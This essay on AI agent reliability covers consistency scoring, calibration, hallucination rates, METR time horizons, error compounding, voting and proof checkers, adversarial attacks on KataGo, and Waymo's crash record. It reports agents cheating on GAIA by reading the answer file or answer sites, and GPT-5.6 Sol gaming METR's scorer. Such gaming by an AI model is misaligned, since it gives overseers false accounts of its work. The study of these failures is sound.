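After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

The team chose its measures before running the experiments so that its expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online, agents could cheat by opening a file that contained the GAIA answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted them. The final version of the study blocks access to both the file and the websites.

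### Scoring repeated attempts

An agent that solves a task in four runs out of five has a success rate *p* of 0.8 and a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², or 0.36. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

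An earlier version of the paper calculated this score incorrectly. It compared the variance with the largest value possible at the same success rate, but used an estimate of variance that is a quarter too high for five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the program raised to zero. An agent that solved a task four times in five scored the same as one that solved it three times. The team corrected the mistake after four readers reported it, and the agents' average scores now range from 0.55 to 0.87.

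Inconsistency also widens the gap between how often an agent solves a task at least once in several tries and how often it solves it every time. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time. An agent that always solved the same 80% of tasks and always failed the rest would score 80% on both measures.

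The agents in the study are closer to the second case. The most accurate one succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85 for consistency. An agent that failed just as often, but at random, would average about 0.49 over five runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result and 0.36 or 0.04 if the results are mixed, so an average of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of the tasks had mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues call consistency low, and it is too low for unattended work. But most of this agent's failures recurred on the same tasks, so a company that tested it thoroughly could find many of its weaknesses in advance.

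### What improved and what did not

The ranges below come from Princeton University's tracker, and the last column gives the study's findings about newer models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Range across the 15 agents | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 | Little improvement |
| Coping with tool failures | 0.81–1.00 | Already near the maximum |
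| Coping with reworded requests | 0.76–0.96 | Modest improvement |
| Confidence that matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 | Clear improvement |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54–0.75 | Some improvement on τ-bench, none on GAIA |
| Following the rules | 0.67–0.99 | Clear improvement |

Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed. Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, report confidence closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7's reported confidence was even lower than its success rate. On τ-bench, every agent was still overconfident, although the newer Claude models were slightly less so.

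An agent can know its average success rate without knowing which tasks it failed. To test whether agents could tell the difference, the researchers took every pair of one success and one failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The highest score was 0.75, but the most accurate agent scored only 0.54, so it could barely tell its successes from its failures. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence improved the success rate no more than discarding answers at random. An airline could not rely on such an agent to pass difficult cases to a human.

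Newer models broke fewer rules, and when they did break one, the damage was usually minor. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to do a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used for the same request could vary widely.

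Rewording a request often hurt an agent's performance more than breaking its tools. Most agents retried after a timeout or found another way, but some did noticeably worse when a user wrote carelessly. Rewording had a stronger effect on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. A misreading can do less damage on τ-bench because only a few actions are valid.

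The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, though they made small gains on τ-bench.

### The study's limits

Two tests are a narrow sample of office work, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task moves the success rate by almost four percentage points. Errors in a test can also make a model look unreliable. When the team removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, nearly every agent's confidence appeared more accurate, because some confident, correct answers to those tasks had been marked wrong.

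The team tried only one scaffold on each test. A scaffold is the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps, and it can greatly affect the model's score. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard run by the same group, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better on the CORE-Bench test with a new scaffold that the group declared the test solved. A better scaffold might improve reliability too, for example by checking each refund against the original payment.

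Other choices may have made the agents look better than in ordinary use. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, which many products leave on. GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models in the study, judged whether the agents had broken the rules and may have missed violations. The study includes none of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed in the second half of 2026.

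### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make models reliable. They accept that a perfect model would be reliable, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve, so there will always be errors to explain. Two equally accurate models can also differ in reliability as much as the steady and erratic agents did.

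This is a good reason to measure reliability separately. The point about harder tests matters less to an employer, because an airline's refund policy does not get harder when a new model comes out. If models' accuracy on that policy rose from 80% to 99.99%, the remaining inconsistency would hardly matter to the airline, even if the same models were erratic on the latest research test.

The disagreement is then about how soon that might happen. In their article for general readers, based on the earlier version of the study, Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight-line projection of the trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They reject the projection because they expect each further nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) to be as hard to gain as the last. If, for instance, the shortfall from 100% halved every two years, it would take nearly seven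 years to fall to a tenth of its present size and would never reach zero. Two years of data from two tests are not enough to show which assumption is right.

### How often models guess

Newer models can be tested on a simpler form of reliability, which is whether they decline to answer a question instead of guessing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. The company divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly or declined to answer. The result, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is in effect how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

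Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra got more questions right than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% correctly. Fable's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The two models with the most correct answers therefore both guessed more than half the time when they did not know the answer.

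The lowest rate was 4%, for certain settings of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came next with 8%. Evidently, a model with little knowledge can still recognise when it doesn't know an answer, or at least decline to answer more often.

A model can have a low rate and still not be useful. One that answered 30 questions in 100 correctly and guessed on 4% of the others would make about three false statements, compared with Fable's 12, but would leave 67 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false statement would do. A pharmacist checking a dose might prefer the model that makes fewer false statements, even if a student practising for a quiz would rather use Fable.

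Guessing rates can also change quickly. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% in late 2025, a year before the Gemini 4 models reached 4%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best net score was 13. Fable's score of 67 is from a harder version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Because the test changed, the difference between 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models now guess more.

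This rapid improvement suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, as we would expect if models guess because tests reward it. It is also evidence against the idea that reliability has stopped improving. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not brought their rates close to Google's, even though their models know more.

A new release can also be worse than its predecessor at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on Artificial Analysis' overall index but lost three on its index of coding agents, mainly because it scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, where it left out important facts more often. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble working out what users want, which he describes as the return of a problem that had seemed to be over. Companies that upgrade to a smarter model therefore need to repeat their old tests.

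### OpenAI's research tasks

Tests made up of questions leave out most of what agents do at work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, twice the 23% they completed in March. But the share of tasks that failed fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%. The failure rate matters more than the doubling to a researcher who wants to delegate work without checking on it.

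The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%), so a manager can give them the monitoring and keep a person on the code without relying on the agents' own confidence. But even their monitoring is well short of 90% reliability, and an agent that missed a fault in an expensive training run could waste more money than it saved.

These figures measure capability more directly than reliability. They are averages over many tasks, as are time horizons, which give the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate. The figures do not show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again, or whether the failures were obvious. OpenAI also chose the tasks and estimated the results itself, and its researchers may have learned over those months which tasks to give an agent.

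### Go programs that lose to simple tricks

The Princeton team left out deliberate attacks, as do most tests of ordinary work. An opponent can make a large difference, as in the board game Go. Go programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

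In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo reacts too late and loses the whole ring, and usually the game. A reasonably good human player would see the threat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

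KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions that had fooled it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each. The new attacker beat the retrained KataGo in 91% of games. For the second defence, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They thought KataGo's usual type of network might be missing the ring because it pieces the board together from small areas. An attacker still won 78% of games against the new program.

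Some of the defences stopped the attacks the researchers already knew about. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples without learning the general lesson. Marcus found the same pattern in his copying experiment. This is discouraging for other uses of AI, because Go should be an easy case, with rules that never change, a small board, and programs that can practise against themselves millions of times.

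KataGo is extremely reliable against opponents who are just trying to play well. The fault almost never appears in ordinary games. People had played against superhuman Go programs for years without noticing it, and the researchers needed a lot of computing to find it. It resembles one of Adams's 5,000-year faults, but once the researchers had published it, a person could exploit it from memory.

### Lagging, stalled or independent

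Rabanser and colleagues describe the parts of reliability as independent of capability. That is true by definition, since a system can be weak and dependable or strong and erratic. In their own data, however, the two rise together. Across the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But ten more percentage points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 more reliability. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate (20% against 83%), while its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half as large (0.15 against 0.31).

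Even this improvement comes partly from how the study measures predictability. For each task, it squares the difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the average of these squares from 1. An agent that reported 90% confidence every time would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, although its confidence would be equally uninformative in both cases. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the link between accuracy and overall reliability. The link between accuracy and consistency is much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.54.

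"Lagging" therefore best describes the overall trend. Reliability has stalled in places, such as the newest models' results on GAIA, but the fall in guessing rates shows that some parts can improve within a year when developers work on them. Robustness against a determined opponent is the closest to being independent of capability, since KataGo was already far better than any human player when it lost to the ring. A company whose agent reads only its own invoices can hope to benefit from the general trend. If the agent also reads emails from strangers, some of those strangers may be looking for a similar weakness, and the company can't tell from a higher average score whether they can find one.

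## Whether errors multiply over long tasks or can be caught

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on a single invoice may still fail at a job with hundreds of steps, because every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

*p*^*n*.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will complete a ten-step job 90% of the time, a 69-step job half the time, and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time.

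The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a Harvard lecture that language models are "doomed". They write one token at a time, and he assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. He added on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If *e* were one in 1,000, a model would get a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens before they answer and are right far more often than that, so either *e* is tiny or the formula doesn't describe them.

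### What the formula assumes

The formula treats all steps as equally hard. In a proof with 98 routine steps and two difficult ones, nearly all the risk is in the difficult ones, and another hundred routine steps would add little risk.

LeCun's argument also assumes that errors are independent, which he called a strong assumption in an interview with Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Suppose an agent misreads one request in a hundred and gets every step of that job wrong, but does the other 99 jobs perfectly. It gets 99% of its steps right and completes 99% of its jobs, however long they are. If it made errors at the same rate but independently, it would complete only 37% of its 100-step jobs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) also finds that how quickly reliability falls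 as a model writes depends on how closely the tokens in its output are related.

The most doubtful assumption is that no error can be corrected. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and fixes it, and an agent can do the same. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether it applies to systems that check their work as they go, and suggests testing it against a model in which errors are recoverable. In one simple such model, an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance of getting back at each step. After many steps it is on track about 95% of the time, whether the task has 200 steps or 200,000. LeCun's formula is a better guide to irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

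### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, has the best-known measurements of how AI systems' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its main set of 228 tasks covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the average time (a geometric mean) that skilled people took when they succeeded at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

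A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. To calculate it, METR fits a curve for each agent:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are fitted to the results. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

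An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to METR data cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, since only five of the 228 are that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This is faster than some specialists expected. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,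 2026).

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Long tasks are the hardest to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its older set that take at least eight hours, and most of the times in the new set are estimates too.

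### Ord's half-life

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's data. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with length in the same way that a radioactive material decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon, or half-life, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

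2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If *h* is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then the horizon for any success rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 *h*, or about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 *h*, or about one sixty-ninth, since 69 equal steps that each succeed 99% of the time have about a 50% chance of all succeeding.

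Ord's model fitted the first data reasonably well, but it implies that 80% horizons are about a third as long as 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found them to be about a fifth as long. The model fits newer data worse. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Metavert, and the last gives the 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts for the same half-life.

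| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

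Each figure is uncertain, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 could be from 5 to 61 hours. But all six models have shorter 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would predict.

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used the more flexible formula

exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*),

where λ sets the overall length of task an agent can manage and *k* sets how the failure rate changes along the way. With *k* at 1, the rate is constant. Hamilton found values near 0.6 for AI agents, which means that the failure rate is highest at the start of a task and then falls. This would make the 80% horizon between six and seven times shorter than the 50% horizon, much closer to the table.

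For people on the same tasks, *k* was about 0.37. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant failure rate and 20% with *k* at 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed 31% of the time. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the order reverses, and the person would be least likely to succeed.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if agents don't get better as they work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 5% chance in each hour of another, and METR gives it equal numbers of both. In the first hour, it will fail on 27.5% of all tasks. By the fifth hour, it will have failed at nearly all the hard ones, so only 8% of the remaining tasks will fail in that hour. The overall rate will have dropped by more than two-thirds, even though the rate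 for each kind of task stayed the same.

Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI agents, which is another problem with treating all minutes alike. Under Ord's model, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should complete 95% of the two-minute tasks but only half of the 30-minute ones. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

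The choice of formula matters most when work must be highly reliable. With a half-life of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes if the failure rate is constant, but only 37 seconds if *k* is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's predicts 99% horizons 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

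The formulas also imply different speeds for adding nines of reliability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the failure rate is constant, an agent that completes a task 99% of the time should reach 99.9% in about a year. With *k* at 0.6, it would take about 20 months. In both cases, each additional nine would take about as long as the last, as Karpathy claimed.

### Dependable wholes from undependable parts

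Early computer designers faced the same problem. Their machines contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail in the middle of a calculation. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that you can build a machine as reliable as you like from unreliable parts, provided that the parts are good enough and you have plenty of them. The method is to do each step several times and take a majority vote on the result before going on to the next.

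The device that counts the votes can fail too. If it errs with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with independent probability η, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1% and the inputs are wrong 5% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. A vote among three such outputs is wrong 1.1% of the time, and the error rate stays just above 1% through any number of further votes. Errors don't accumulate, because each vote removes most of the earlier ones. The result still can't be more reliable than the last voting device, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and took the value on most of them as the answer. If ε is above one in six, voting can't remove errors as fast as the devices add them, and after enough stages the output is no better than a coin toss.

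Voting can help language models in the same way. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them will be right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. With five answers, the probability rises to 99.1%. But if a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, a vote of three will be right only 35% of the time.

Having agents vote works much better after every step than only at the end of a job. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time. If three such agents each do the whole job before voting, at least two will usually get it wrong. If they vote after every step, each step comes out right 99.97% of the time and the whole job 97% of the time.

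*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's study had failed at about eight disks. The paper's system, MAKER, made a separate call to a language model for each move, giving it the current position and the procedure to follow. It repeated the call until one move was ahead by three votes, then went on to the next position. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move. A weaker rule, in which the first move to get three votes won, worked as well.

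The mathematics explains why so few votes were enough. If each call is right with probability *p*, and the system waits for a lead of *k* votes, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*).

If *p* is 99.8%, a model without voting has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about eight in a billion, and the chance of a perfect game is about 99%. This takes roughly three calls per move.

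This is a strong reply to the claim that errors must multiply. But a task has to be divided into pieces before anyone can vote on them, and the Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide, because each move depends only on the current position and a rule that people already know. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. In debugging a large program, for instance, each repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

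### Errors that voters share

Even in the million-step experiment, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggested that something about those positions made the model err repeatedly. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they treated as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors have a common cause that misleads all three. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time, instead of the 97.2% it would reach if their errors were independent. A thousand voters would do only slightly better, since they would still all be wrong 5% of the time. Copies of one model are especially prone to shared errors.

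In METR's data, agents attempt each task several times, and the outcomes of those attempts are strongly correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on no attempts, and the rest on only some attempts.

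This makes retrying much less useful than one would expect from the average success rate. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on every such task, it would solve 97% of them given five attempts and a perfect way to recognise a success. With the pattern METR found, it would solve only about 66%, because it fails some tasks on every attempt.

### What a checker adds

If a checker can recognize a correct answer, only one attempt has to succeed, rather than the majority that a vote requires. If an agent proves a theorem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, 44 attempts will produce at least one proof 99% of the time. A majority vote among the same attempts would be useless because about nine in ten of them would be wrong.

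The checker has to use few resources, because it will run many times, and it has to be more trustworthy than the agent. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, it will accept those 100 and nine wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If only ten are right, it will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. The worse the agent is, the more likely it is that retrying until the checker accepts an answer will produce a wrong one.

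Proof checkers such as Lean meet both requirements in mathematics. A small core program tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so mathematicians need to trust that program but not whoever wrote the proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures.

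Mathematicians have also accepted very long proofs that no computer had checked. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures, has a proof of about 15,000 pages. If each page had an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were would be about one in three million. Mathematicians did find gaps in the proof, but the result survived because they could repair them, so in human mathematics too, multiplying the chances of error was a poor way to predict whether a result would hold.

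Software can also be proved correct, but Hoare found that hardly anyone wrote such proofs, largely because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. An AI that can write mathematical proofs may be able to write these with much less human work. A proof covers every input within its scope, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proofs therefore offer a way around the problem Butler and Finelli found, that nobody could test a program for long enough to show it was safe.

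However, each proof covers only the specific claim proved. Suppose a proof shows that a program running one operation at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or simultaneous operations, and it doesn't show that the program computes the right results.

### Work without a checker

Most work has nothing like Lean. Software tests are the nearest equivalent in everyday use, but they miss a lot. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The rejected changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR likewise found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

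Work that depends on judgement is harder still. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", a year after rating every model clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

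Without a checker for these tasks, an agent can't tell which of its attempts to keep, and its developers have trouble training it to do better. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which depends on rewarding right answers automatically. Choices of research direction are difficult to reward this way because they may take months to prove right or wrong.

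Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He estimates the 80% horizon on that work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours and six hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times as long. Some critics suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. This could matter a good deal, because if 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But employees at other companies also ask for things that turn out to be impossible, and a dependable agent would have to notice and say so.

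### Errors in the specification

A checker can also be given the wrong specification. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will confirm that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The Boeing 737 MAX's software had a faulty specification, so checking the software against it would not have prevented the crashes.

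Mathematics has the same problem on a smaller scale. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, for convenience, so a carelessly written statement may be provable for a reason unrelated to the intended theorem. The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. Any mathematician could check that a formal version means the same thing. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups would take longer to check, since it has to define 26 exceptional groups as well as several infinite families.

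Agents sometimes exploit gaps in automatic scoring. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on test tasks, getting credit from the scorer without doing the work as intended. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It also reviewed a range of models' attempts at tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

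Voting and retrying can't correct a faulty specification, because every attempt follows the same wrong instructions. If 5% of a company's instructions to its agents are wrong, at least 5% of the finished work will be wrong, even if the agents carry out every step perfectly. Specifications are hard to get right partly because some requests have no single right answer. Majumdar separates the uncertainty that more context would remove from the uncertainty that remains because the task itself is ambiguous. An agent can remove the first kind by asking its user what a "short" summary means. But if two managers want different things from the same report, someone has to decide whose request to follow before anyone can check the report.

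## What happened where unreliable AI was put to work

Companies and armies already use AI for plenty of work that no checker can verify. The results have depended largely on how much harm a mistake did and who suffered it. The makers of driverless cars had the most obvious reason to make their AI reliable first, because one bad decision can kill someone.

### How driverless taxis reached the public

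In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be riding in self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix eight years later, in 2020. Waymo's later forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2018 it planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In November 2026 its fleet had 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). They were giving just over half a million rides a week, or just over 70,000 a day, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

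Waymo got even this far only by making the job easier. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they drive themselves without supervision, but only under certain conditions. No car has reached Level 5, which has no such limits. Waymo started in one city and added others after trials on closed courses and then on public roads. By late 2026 it was operating in 15, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The cities in its safety statistics get hardly any snow, and it did not offer the public freeway trips until November 2025.

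The cars can also contact a person for more information about their surroundings when they encounter something unusual. Waymo says on its safety page that this is part of the reason it could expand safely. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua, "It is not autonomous driving", because so many people are working behind the scenes. The agents in the Princeton study mostly lacked the cars' ability to detect when they need help and request it.

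When a fault appears, Waymo can further narrow the conditions in which its cars drive. In 2026 it recalled cars that might drive onto flooded roads. As an interim remedy, it restricted the cars more in bad weather and updated their maps, according to a notice from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). All the affected cars had this update by 20 April, although Waymo was still developing a permanent fix.

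### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crash rates per million miles, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
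| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, when human drivers would have been in about 1,023. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are three and 58. Luck could matter with a number as small as three, but even nine, roughly the top of the 95% confidence range, would be about 85% below the human figure.

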